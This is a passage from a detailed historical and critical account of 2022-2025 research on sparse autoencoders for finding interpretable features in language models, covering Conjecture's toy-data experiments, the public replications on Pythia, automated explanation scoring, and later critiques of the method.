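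The simplest sign that the dictionary or the L1 coefficient is too large is the appearance of dead neurons. If a dictionary has more directions than the data has features, the surplus neurons have nothing useful to represent, and the L1 penalty pushes their activations towards zero. In the artificial data, a neuron counted as dead if it had not activated in the last 500 batches. Dead neurons almost never appeared in dictionaries of the right size or smaller, but they did appear when the dictionary or the L1 coefficient became too large. The largest dictionary without dead neurons was the true size, and the largest coefficient without them was 0.177, well inside the range from 0.03 to 0.3.

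The team called a flat stretch in the losses "loss stickiness". As the L1 coefficient α rises, the reconstruction error stays roughly constant for a while and then jumps. The L1 loss has a similar flat stretch before it drops to zero, where no hidden units activate. The MMCS is high where the two flat stretches coincide. To see both in one plot, the team took the logarithm of each loss, subtracted its mean, divided by its standard deviation, and added the two results. The plot was a fair guide to the L1 coefficient but a poor one to the dictionary size.

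They also compared dictionaries with one another, on the principle that there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way to be right. If two autoencoders with different random starts both find the true features, their dictionaries should match. The team computed the MMCS between each dictionary and the larger ones, with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features, and expected the following:

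| Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right size | Right size | The highest possible |
| Too small | Right size | Lower, because the smaller one has learned mixtures, or only the commonest features |
| Right size | Too large | About the highest possible, because the surplus units don't count |
| Too large | Larger still | High, but lower than above, because dead units in one don't match those in the other |

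Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and the team reported that it did. The published heatmap fits this less well, because the highest agreement appears to lie at half the right size, with α around 0.18. A gap in the reasoning about small dictionaries could explain this. If a small dictionary learns the most common true features cleanly, and a larger one learns those and others, every direction in the small dictionary has a near-perfect match and agreement is high. High agreement can then show that the features are real without showing that the dictionary has all of them.

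### An alternative to the L1 penalty

In an appendix, the team describes training autoencoders on noisy inputs. Trenton Bricken, who commented on the draft, had reported with colleagues in 2022 that such denoising autoencoders develop sparse features without being trained explicitly for sparsity. In Conjecture's experiments, which used simpler data with independent and equally frequent features, these autoencoders also recovered the true features.

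The team had hoped that adding a little noise would widen the range of workable L1 coefficients and so make the search easier, but it made almost no difference. The workable range for the amount of noise was narrower than the range for the L1 coefficient, and the denoising autoencoders usually had a very slightly lower MMCS than the noiseless ones. The team dropped the noise because it would have added another sensitive setting to tune.

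### A small language model

The team then tested the method on a transformer it had trained on Wikipedia text. The model followed the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and had six layers, 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The team trained autoencoders on the activations of its MLP layers, with dictionaries of up to 102,400 directions, and made the same plots as for the artificial data. The plots looked different, which suggested that the artificial data was not a good model of the real activations.

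No dictionary, even the largest, had dead neurons, which for the language model the team defined as neurons that went 3,000 batches without activating. The combined loss fell sharply at about 1,024 directions and had a flat region around 32,000, but it showed no clear peak that would indicate the right size. The drop may have occurred because MLP layers in GPT-2 designs have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which would be 1,024 here, and a dictionary of that size can copy the layer neuron by neuron.

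The most discouraging plot showed the agreement between dictionaries. The MMCS between dictionaries of different sizes never exceeded about 0.4 (a cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66 degrees), so the features that one autoencoder found were mostly not those that another found. A faint "finger" of higher agreement appeared, as it had in the artificial data, but the team couldn't tell whether it ended before their largest dictionary.

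The team listed seven possible reasons for the mismatch. Some concerned the autoencoders, which may have been too small, or may not have finished learning their features even though their losses had levelled off. Others concerned the language model. A real feature might be a spread of directions instead of a single one, or the activations might contain background noise that no dictionary can explain. The rest concerned the artificial data. It had only twice as many features as dimensions, its correlations and frequencies might have been unrealistic, and its directions could have negative entries while MLP activations are usually positive. The team suggested ways to imitate several of these conditions, such as adding jitter to the true directions. They also proposed training a transformer on a simple algorithmic task. Such a task can involve fewer features than natural language, and it would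 let them work out how sparse the features are likely to be.

### "Over 100,000 features"

Readers remembered the estimate that the layer might contain more than 100,000 features, which was based on the absence of dead neurons. In the artificial data, dictionaries with too many directions produced dead neurons. The language model produced none even at 102,400 directions, so perhaps that dictionary was still too small. A total of 102,400 features would be 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of the residual stream, which the team described as "a lot of superposition".

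They argued that the number was not absurd. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so there is room for that many features, and the model's vocabulary of 50,304 tokens is of the same order of magnitude. They also told readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt", and said that the neurons might stay alive for other reasons, such as noise.

The inference was weak, because an absence of dead units can reflect the training more than the data. Hidden units die during training, so an autoencoder trained too briefly may have few dead units whatever the number of features. The team had stored about 15 million activations, or roughly 150 for each direction in the largest dictionary. Bricken and colleagues later used 8 billion for dictionaries of comparable size. Training choices also affect dead units directly. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse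 Autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found changes to the method that leave few dead units even in their largest autoencoders.

The ratio of 400 to 1 is also shaky, because it compares the number of features with the size of the smaller residual stream, while the autoencoders worked on MLP activations. Compared with the 1,024 MLP neurons, the ratio would be 100 to 1. The team was inconsistent about which activations it used, and described the data as residual stream vectors of size 256 when discussing storage.

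This estimate made the team pessimistic about scaling. Activations from one layer of a tiny model took up about 8 gigabytes, and the autoencoders were many times larger than the layers they analysed. If the ratio held or grew, sparse coding on the largest models might cost more than training them. Repeating the analysis during training, which the team considered important for safety, would cost even more. The team therefore found it "increasingly attractive" to build models without superposition, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed. They thought the work on sparse coding might still help with this, because such models would probably have very sparse activations.

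The worry about cost was reasonable, though not for the reason given. Gao and colleagues agree that autoencoders must be very large to recover all the relevant features of a language model. They also found clean scaling laws, by which results change predictably with an autoencoder's size and sparsity. These laws make it possible to plan for the expense, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a useful dictionary, but they don't settle what a complete one would cost.

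### The April 2023 update

The team had little time for the project after December. On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides about work done mainly in January and February. They made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions. Feature frequencies now followed a power law, which leaves more moderately rare features than an exponential decay does. They also made the language model far smaller. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had only 16 dimensions, and they studied an MLP layer of 64 neurons.

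The plots for the two kinds of data now looked much more alike. The team suspected that the earlier mismatch had come from severely undertrained autoencoders, one of the seven reasons on their December list. The new experiment is consistent with that but can't prove it, because the artificial data, the size of the model and the amount of data per feature all changed at once. The team dropped the combined-loss plot, which Sharkey described in the comments as "pretty cursed", and relied on dead neurons and agreement between dictionaries.

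Very tentatively, they put the number of features in the layer at between 512 and 1,024, or 8 to 16 per neuron. They estimated that about 600 of them were easy to label. For the first time in the project, the reader could look at individual features, because the slides included a random sample of 31 with short descriptions. Many seem clear:

- a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr"
- the "9" in dates beginning with 19
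- Greek letters
- a colon after the word "question"
- decimal points in numbers in inequalities

Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 features as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responds both to equations and to words about the brain. One feature was perhaps dead. Several features they did not mark as polysemantic also respond to unrelated things, such as one for the word "parking" and the token "Im", and another for August, March and the word "section". Excluding all of these, about two thirds of the sample looks clean.

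That share is promising, but the team did not compare the features with the layer's 64 neurons or with random directions, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder improved on what was already there. The slides listed this comparison as a next step, along with automated labelling, larger models, experiments that silence or swap a feature inside the model, and tracing how features connect into circuits.

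### Publishing early

In the December report, the team explained that they were publishing half-finished work to spread the news that "no fancy sparse coding methods are needed", at least on toy data, so that others could start extracting features in parallel, and to get early criticism. They left out the code to save the work of preparing it, but promised to include it in any final report. At the time, Conjecture had a policy of publishing quick, rough results and putting impact ahead of rigour.

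Sharkey defended the policy in a later review of *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, written after the papers by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues had come out. He considered criticism of the policy undue and thought the two papers partly vindicated it, because they had developed the method in complementary directions. He estimated that the policy had advanced the field by between a few days and four months.

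But he called the language model results underwhelming and strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. He also thought the method itself had unsolved problems. Autoencoders find directions that can be separated in the activations, but the network may not use those directions, and the features are probably too fine-grained.

He most regretted giving the figure "over 100,000" for the language model. The report had attached warnings to it, but he had the impression that many people read too much into it anyway. He wrote that it would have been better to give no specific figure, or to leave out the language model results altogether.

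## The public replications of June and July 2023

Conjecture published its method but kept its code private, so anyone who wanted to try sparse autoencoders on a language model in early 2023 had to write their own code. On 2 June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith (who also publishes as Logan Riggs) posted a replication of Conjecture's experiments on artificial data, with public code that others could modify. Over the next six weeks, they and Robert Huben applied the method to real language models, posting results as they got them.

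The first post reproduced three of Conjecture's plots: how well the dictionary matched the true features, how many neurons died, and how closely dictionaries of different sizes agreed. Two of the Conjecture researchers helped with the replication. Lee Sharkey answered questions, and Pierre Peigné shared some of the code for generating the data. Cunningham and Smith also mentioned two other replications, by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. They planned to try small transformers, to test by automated scoring whether the directions were easier to interpret than neurons, and to move to larger models. By mid-July they had started on all three.

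### Huben's explanation

On 16 June Huben posted an explanation of the Conjecture report, written partly to clarify it for himself. He treated the problem as undoing a matrix multiplication, and asked when sparse, non-negative feature strengths make that possible. In his simplest case only one feature is active at a time, so each feature's activations form a ray from the origin. As long as no two features lie along the same line, every activation has exactly one explanation, however many features share the plane.

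That case assumes one already knows the features. Huben presented the harder task of finding them as a game. One player secretly picks three perpendicular directions in space and gives the other a set of points, each a mixture of two of those directions. The other player has to identify the directions. The game can be won because the points all lie on three planes, and each pair of planes meets along one of the secret directions.

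The objection that agreement between Conjecture's dictionaries seemed to peak at half the right size also comes from Huben's post.

### A small transformer and a scaling error

On the same day, Cunningham reported in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that he and Smith had moved on to a real but tiny language model. They trained it with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's public code for GPT-style models. It had six layers, a residual stream of 32 dimensions and 128 neurons per MLP layer, twice the width of the model in Conjecture's April update. It was a poor language model. After nine hours of training on four consumer graphics cards, its loss was 5.13, equivalent to choosing among about 170 equally likely tokens. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the activations of the MLP in layer 2.

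While comparing these dictionaries they found a mistake in the loss. Conjecture's version, which the replication had copied, divided the L1 term by the number of dictionary elements, m:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/m)(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The penalty per unit of feature activation is therefore α/m, which falls as the dictionary grows. Suppose five true features, each with strength 1, produce an activation. An autoencoder that has found those features gives feature activations that sum to 5 whether it has 512 hidden units or 4,096, since the surplus units stay at zero. With α at 0.1, the total penalty is about 0.001 for the smaller dictionary and one eighth of that for the larger. The larger dictionary needs an α of 0.8 to get the same pressure towards sparsity.

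This explains why good settings in Conjecture's plots lay along a diagonal. It made tuning harder, because researchers had to find a new α for every dictionary size and because two dictionaries trained with the same α differed in the strength of the sparsity penalty as well as in size. It may also have weakened the evidence for "over 100,000" features. At any given α, the penalty on Conjecture's dictionary of 102,400 directions was one hundredth as strong as on a dictionary of 1,024, and a weaker penalty kills fewer neurons.

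When Cunningham and Smith removed the division, the diagonal lines became vertical, and one coefficient worked across a wide range of sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the paper that grew out of this work, uses a loss without the division. In his later review of *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey explained that the team had wanted to keep the L1 loss per dictionary element roughly constant as dictionaries grew, which makes no sense if the number of true features is fixed. He credited Logan Smith with finding the problem but added that he was going from memory. Cunningham's post illustrated the problem with a diagram by Huben, and it is unclear whether Smith or Huben saw the pattern first.

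Some of the features learned from the small transformer seemed to have clear themes, such as letters that stand for variables in equations, but Cunningham had looked only at the strongest activations and had no baselines yet. He also checked whether each feature involved only a few neurons, as some accounts of how networks use their MLP layers predict, using an index that is 1 for a feature on a single neuron and 128 for one spread evenly over the whole layer. The features that several dictionaries agreed on averaged 85, close to the average of 82 for random directions, so the autoencoder was not simply finding small groups of neurons.

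### Two kinds of feature

Conjecture had measured agreement between dictionaries by the mean max cosine similarity. Cunningham looked at the individual scores, one for each direction in the smaller dictionary, and saw two peaks in their distribution. Some directions scored near 1, meaning that the larger dictionary contained a nearly identical direction, and others scored only about 0.3.

On 22 June, Huben took this up in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*. Cunningham gave him the weights of six autoencoders trained on the same 128-neuron layer with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and dictionary sizes doubling from 256 to 8,192. Huben suspected that the lower peak was due to chance. He generated random dictionaries of the same sizes, scored them in the same way, and compared the scores below 0.5 with those of the learned dictionaries. The two histograms looked almost the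 same. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the distance from the learned scores to the random ones was a little larger than the distance between random sets, but within a factor of two.

A direction that matched one larger dictionary usually matched another as well, so the upper peak was not an accident of one training run. The proportions changed with size:

| Dictionary size | Share of directions with a close match in a larger dictionary |
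|---|---|
| 256 | more than 90 percent |
| 4,096 | less than 25 percent |

The number of well-matched directions still rose as dictionaries grew, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster. An average can make this look like general disagreement. If a quarter of the directions score 1 and the rest score 0.3, the mean is about 0.48, even though a quarter of the dictionary is stable. The low averages that discouraged Conjecture's team in December could have hidden a similar pattern.

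Huben suggested that the unmatched directions could be dead neurons, attempts to fit noise, or real features that the larger dictionary had missed. He had no evidence to choose between these explanations, and he did not test whether people could interpret the well-matched directions.

### Dollar signs in Pythia

Smith then studied that question in Pythia-70M, a model he had not trained himself. It is one of the smallest in a family of public language models from EleutherAI, an open research group. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, posted on 5 July, Smith examined the MLP in layer 2, which has 2,048 neurons. He estimated that an autoencoder could eventually learn 8,000 to 16,000 features there, or four to eight per neuron.

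Smith's main example was feature 52, which closely matched a feature in a separately trained dictionary, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. It activates on a dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics, but not on the one that closes it. Smith searched half a million tokens for the strongest activations, then tried to disprove his interpretation. A weak activation of 0.14 came from "$ 100 billion tariff", so he also tested contexts about money. Adding the word "sold" to the context cut the activation sharply. He also put every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, before "for all $". Only 97 lowered the activation, and those with the largest effect were related to money. However, when he ran single tokens through the model without context, only the first of those that activated the feature most was what he expected.

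Smith then removed the feature's direction from the layer. Only the model's predictions of LaTeX-related tokens changed, with some becoming more likely and others less. Yun and colleagues had not run this test on BERT. He also tried to read the feature's effect directly from its direction using the logit lens, which converts a direction into scores for each word the model might predict next, but got nothing meaningful.

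A dictionary can also look interpretable because it has copied neurons that were already monosemantic. Smith had another dictionary that seemed to have done this, with most of its features tracking a single neuron each. Feature 52, by contrast, involved between 3 and 80 neurons, or perhaps several hundred, depending on how he counted. He had chosen it because it was spread over many neurons, so it shows that the method can find such a feature but not how often it does.

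The figure of 600 is less certain than the case study. Smith spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features with the highest agreement scores, so the claim for the rest seems to depend on agreement between dictionaries. He also sampled low-scoring features but could not judge most of them, because they had activated fewer than ten times, and usually never. This fits Huben's first explanation, dead neurons. After training on more data, Smith added a note that he had found more low-scoring features that seemed meaningful, which also supports the third explanation.

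A few days later, in *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, Smith wrote that he had found more than 3,000 features in the residual stream after layer 2 of the same model. The residual stream has 512 dimensions. His examples came from a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, which is too small to contain 3,000 features, so the total must come from his largest dictionary, of about 4,000, or from several dictionaries together. Most of the features stood for single words, or short combinations, and affected which word the model predicted next. The more unusual ones included:

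- the question-and-answer format of the website Stack Exchange, which faded when he deleted the "Q" at the start
- titles in capitals, where removing the feature lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4, a fall in probability of about 55 times
- the first part of a surname, which favoured "Jr", "Sr" and endings such as "hoff" and "worth"
- the word "and" after another word, which favoured "alike" and "respectively"

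This time the logit lens worked, which is not surprising because the model's output layer acts directly on the residual stream, whereas the MLP's neurons affect it only through another set of weights. One commenter noted that the "and" feature could not be just a copy of a word embedding, so the model must compute it. Another suggested that it was one of a family of features for the previous word, and had turned up first because "and" is so common. Smith mostly agreed. He had written the post quickly and said he still had to compare the features with baselines.

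### Automated scores

Cunningham published baseline comparisons on 17 July in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*. OpenAI had recently published a method for scoring neurons, in which one language model writes an explanation of a neuron and another uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Cunningham scored between 40 and 150 features from each dictionary and compared their scores with those of individual neurons, random directions, and the directions found by principal components analysis and independent components analysis.

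On the MLP in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the sparse autoencoder's features beat all of these baselines. The first 30 or so principal components did well, but later ones did no better than neurons. Feature 1 of the learned dictionary scored 0.38 with an explanation that said it detects the dollar sign in financial data. It also activated on "£" and "€", at 5.5 and 3.7 against 4.9 for "$", so a better explanation would have mentioned currencies in general. Because the score depends on the explanation as well as the feature, it can underrate a clean feature.

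A sparse autoencoder's hidden unit also has an advantage over a bare direction, because its bias and ReLU set weak activations to zero. Cunningham tested whether that explained the result. Giving neurons and random directions a similar bias made no noticeable difference to the main score, and the learned features still scored higher without their bias, so the directions themselves were better. But this dictionary had 2,048 entries for 2,048 neurons, so it was not overcomplete. The experiment showed that some directions are more interpretable than the neurons, but it did not show that there are more features than neurons, which is the central claim of superposition.

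In the residual stream at layer 2, the learned features scored no higher on average than the stream's own coordinates on the usual mixture of strongly activating and random text fragments. This was confusing because nobody expected the coordinates to mean much. When Cunningham scored the two kinds of fragment separately, the learned features scored higher on both.

Because the score is a correlation, it can be high even when an explanation accounts for none of the variation within a passage. For example, a coordinate might stay near 8 throughout a passage full of numbers and near 1 throughout an ordinary passage, with small fluctuations in each. The explanation "numbers" would predict the difference between the passages almost perfectly, so the score over both would be high. Cunningham found coordinates that behaved like this and concluded that the learned features were clearly better for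 understanding how the model processes text within a passage. That conclusion is reasonable, but he reached it after the planned measure had failed to show an advantage.

Features that two dictionaries agreed on scored higher than the rest. Cunningham suggested that dictionaries may agree most on common, simple features, since some of the shared ones had explanations such as "instances of the indefinite article 'a'". The 70 features that Smith checked by hand could therefore be more interpretable than most.

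### How the group formed

The project was based on EleutherAI's Discord server, where anyone could follow or contribute in a public thread. Cunningham and Smith had begun before the summer session of SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and Cunningham produced the July scoring work as part of the programme. Aidan Ewart, of the Bristol AI Safety Centre, had joined by then. Sharkey, who had left Conjecture, answered questions in early June and went on to comment on drafts. He later said he had supervised the project. He and the four others co-wrote the September paper.

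In June, Cunningham estimated that scoring cost about 20 cents a query and asked readers for a few thousand dollars. By 17 July, OpenAI was providing GPT-4 credits and EleutherAI was providing the computing power. The group had started as volunteers, but by September Smith had support from the Long Term Future Fund and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

The replication was not independent of Conjecture, since Sharkey was involved from the first post, but its open code helped researchers answer questions faster. Huben could examine the two peaks within a week of Cunningham's post because he had the trained weights, and an outsider could repeat Smith's work on Pythia without first training a language model. About a year later, Smith referred another researcher, who was working on toy models with correlated features, to the replication code, which Cunningham still hosted.

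## Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023

In September 2023 the volunteers turned their forum posts into a paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Cunningham, Ewart and Smith contributed equally, and Sharkey was by then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop and then published it at the machine learning conference ICLR 2024, whose proceedings list Huben first. Their posts had covered one layer at a time, but for the paper they compared learned features with the alternatives in every layer of a small model. They also tested whether changing the features changes the model's predictions.

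### The autoencoder and its training

The group used Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied, mostly on the residual stream. The ratio of hidden units to dimensions, R, ranged from 0.5 to 8, which gives 256 to 4,096 features for the smaller model. They trained each autoencoder on 5 to 50 million activations, recorded while the model processed text from the Pile, a large public dataset. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card.

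The encoder and decoder share a single matrix M, a design known as tied weights:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

The loss is squared error plus an L1 penalty with coefficient α. The autoencoder uses each row of M, which has length one, both to detect a feature in the activation x and to rebuild x from the feature's strength c. Cunningham and colleagues expected the detecting and defining directions to be nearly the same anyway. Using one direction for both also halves the memory needed and makes clear which direction is the feature.

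This is the encoder from the example with three directions in a plane, plus a bias. When two of those features were active together, its output for each was half the true strength. An untied encoder can learn to compensate for some overlaps, but a tied one can change only its bias unless the dictionary changes. In practice the learned biases were always negative. With a bias of −0.1, a feature active alone at strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and one active at 0.05 comes out as 0. The bias filters out faint interference from other features but also lowers every real activation.

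Conjecture's team had looked for peaks and flat stretches in their plots that would point to the right settings. Cunningham and colleagues found only a smooth trade-off, in which raising α increased sparsity and reduced accuracy with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features, though they said it would take many more experiments to confirm. If they are right, this undermines the reasoning behind Conjecture's comparison of dictionaries, which assumed that a single correct way exists.

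### How automated scoring works

Checking features by hand, as Smith had done, is too slow for thousands of them. The group instead used the scoring method of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which OpenAI published on 9 May 2023. OpenAI designed it for individual neurons, but it works for anything that assigns a number to each token. The group's version went as follows:

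1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. Record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments on which the feature is most active. Show five of them to GPT-4, along with the activations, and ask it to explain when the feature activates.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. Ask it to predict the feature's activation on each token.
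4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations over all 640 tokens. This is the score.

The group skipped features that varied on fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. Bills and colleagues had used GPT-4 for the predictions as well, but scoring requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public API returned those only for GPT-3.5.

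For example, suppose the explanation is "legal terms" and the text is "the lawyer went to the court". The simulating model might predict activations of 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the real activations are 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 8, the correlation is 0.87. If the feature also responds to "went" with a strength of 6, the correlation drops to 0.61. So a feature that responds to unrelated things tends to score badly, unless the explanation mentions them all. Correlation doesn't depend on overall scale, so doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

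Neurons do poorly on this test. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's public summary of the work, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the GPT-2 model they studied scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their class notes *Automated Interpretability*, report an average of 0.147 for the neurons of layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions that score well. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. The final directions averaged 0.718. Some directions are therefore far easier to explain than neurons, but the search optimized the score directly. A sparse autoencoder is trained without reference to the score, so a high score is stronger evidence about its features.

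A high-scoring explanation can still be poor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) compared the text that activates a neuron with the text that fits GPT-4's explanation of it. Even for the best-explained 0.6 percent of neurons, precision was only 0.64. The paper also found little or no evidence that the neurons play the causal role in the model that their explanations imply. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its method describes how a neuron's activation correlates with the input text and leaves out the neuron's effect on later computation.

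### Scores by layer

The first five features in one dictionary for layer 1 of Pythia-70M, in an arbitrary order, give an idea of the raw material:

| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
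| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The features' scores average about 0.31. According to GPT-4's description, the feature with the highest score responds to two unrelated things, so a high score doesn't show that a feature is monosemantic.

For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each method at each layer of the residual stream, using dictionaries of 1,024 features. They scored only a sample partly because of cost. EleutherAI later estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. The alternative methods were the same as in Cunningham's July post and included independent components analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data least resembles a bell curve.

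The paper gives the averages only as a chart. In the early layers the learned features score far above all the alternatives, but their lead shrinks with depth. By layer 4 they are level with ICA, and in layer 5, the last, they are barely ahead. The group ran ICA on only about 4 million activations because the implementation available to them was slow. Cunningham said this was 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders received, and he thought that more might improve the baseline. But ICA cannot find more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot produce an overcomplete dictionary.

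The group suggested that the decline may occur because either the autoencoders or the scoring works less well in later layers. Features in later layers build on earlier ones and may be more complex. The best way to explain them may be by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 had no information about that effect. GPT-4 also tends to miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token.

Cunningham and colleagues ran two checks on the comparison. When they used only random fragments for scoring, every method's scores fell, but the learned features stayed ahead, most clearly in the early layers. They also limited principal components and ICA to a fixed number of active directions at a time, to match the sparsity of the learned features. The limit accounted for only a small part of the gap.

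In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, from that summer, the learned features at layer 2 only matched the residual stream's own coordinates, which clearly beat random directions. In September the learned features beat the coordinates, which did no better than random directions. The group now set the coordinates' negative activations to zero, which may account for some of the change. Either way, this baseline is sensitive to small choices in the procedure.

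The scores also provide little evidence about superposition. Features from small dictionaries, including those with fewer features than dimensions, were about as interpretable as features from large ones. The evidence for an overcomplete code was a count of live features, those that activated more than 10 times in 10 million tokens. On the residual stream, dictionaries could grow to at least four times the number of dimensions before features began to die. This is encouraging, but a live feature may not be real, and Huben had found that most directions in the larger dictionaries had no close match elsewhere.

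The method worked less well on the MLP layers. The learned features still scored higher than the neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving no more usable features than neurons. Many features died even without a sparsity penalty. Cunningham and colleagues attributed this to the nonlinearity, which leaves much of the input space unused, so that features get stuck where they rarely activate. Giving the encoder and decoder separate weights kept more features alive. The researchers acknowledged that their training could not reliably find overcomplete dictionaries in the middle of the MLP, so the abstract's claim that superposition can be resolved rests mainly on the residual stream results.

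### Scores from untrained models

If interpretable features reveal what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of normal models and of models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As a control, they fed trained models a new random vector for every token, even when the same token repeated.

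The features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones, and both scored far above the control. Heap and colleagues offered two possible explanations, and toy experiments gave some support to both. The first is that text may itself consist of sparse features, such as which word is present, and a random network may preserve that structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse vector of word properties and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse z and a new set of directions, so a sparse autoencoder has as much to find as before. The second is that random networks may add sparse structure of their own.

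Heap and colleagues' test differs from the 2023 one in its autoencoders and its scoring. The autoencoders had dictionaries 64 times the size of the residual stream and kept only the 32 strongest features per token. For scoring, a language model judged whether highlighted tokens fit a feature's explanation, instead of predicting activations. Heap and colleagues did not rerun the comparison with principal components or ICA, so the finding that learned features are easier to explain than other directions in the same activations still stands. But it no longer follows that an interpretable feature reflects something the model learned to compute. An untrained network might also yield features like those for the letter "W" or the number "5".

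Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This fits the 2023 suggestion that features in later layers are more complex, and it means that the automated score does not measure the aspect of the features that training changes most.

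### Changing the model's answer

An untrained model can't do a task, so experiments on a model's behaviour are a better guide to what it has learned. Cunningham and colleagues chose indirect object identification, in which a model completes text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the correct name, "Bob". Researchers had already studied the task closely in GPT-2 Small.

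The group wanted to make the model answer as if it had read a different sentence. They ran Pythia-410M on a target sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the feature activations at one layer. They then ran it on the original sentence, and at every token moved a chosen set F of features to their values from the target:

x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ, summed over the features j in F

Here cⱼ is a feature's activation on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ its activation on the target, and fⱼ its direction. They chose F by using an existing algorithm, ACDC, to rank the features by how much patching each one helped, averaged over 50 sentences. They measured success by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the unpatched model's predictions on the target, which is zero when the two are identical.

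At layer 11, patching the learned features came closer to the target than patching the same number of principal components, and it changed the activations less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. The paper plots these results but does not report how many features it takes to flip the answer from one name to the other.

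The advantage runs out when the aim is an exact match. Patching every principal component replaces x with the target activation, and the divergence falls to zero. Patching every learned feature gives

x′ = x̂(target) + (x − x̂)

which is the reconstruction of the target activation plus whatever the autoencoder failed to capture of the original one. That leftover belongs to the wrong sentence, so some divergence remains. It was larger for sparser dictionaries, which reconstruct less accurately.

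Principal components are a weak baseline, since nobody expects a model to store names along the directions of greatest variance. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a stronger one on the same task in GPT-2 Small. They built a dictionary using labels for the names in each sentence and their order. Its direction for "the indirect object is John", for example, is the average activation over sentences where that is true minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three directions, one for each name and one for the order of the names. To change the indirect object from John to Mary, they subtract the John direction and add the Mary direction.

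Makelov and colleagues let the autoencoders make an edit of the same size, two features in total. Autoencoders with the original L1 design did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and worse still when trained on general text. Newer designs, especially those that keep only a fixed number of features active, came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on sentences from the task.

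That last group most resembles the autoencoders of 2023, though this was not a replication, because Makelov and colleagues studied a different model and worked on the outputs of attention heads. They also pointed out that counting edits can mislead, since a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of names and word order could change the answer with a single swap without separating names from word order. Cunningham and colleagues were partly protected against this because they also measured the size of each edit. Their claim that dictionaries locate the relevant features more precisely than principal components still holds, but the comparison with supervised features makes it doubtful that their dictionaries had isolated the variables the model uses for the task.

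The supervised standard also has weaknesses, because researchers have to know the relevant variables beforehand and the sentences all follow a template. Cunningham and colleagues expected their result to extend to similar tasks because they had not trained the dictionary for this one, but they said more work was needed.

### Apostrophes and closing brackets

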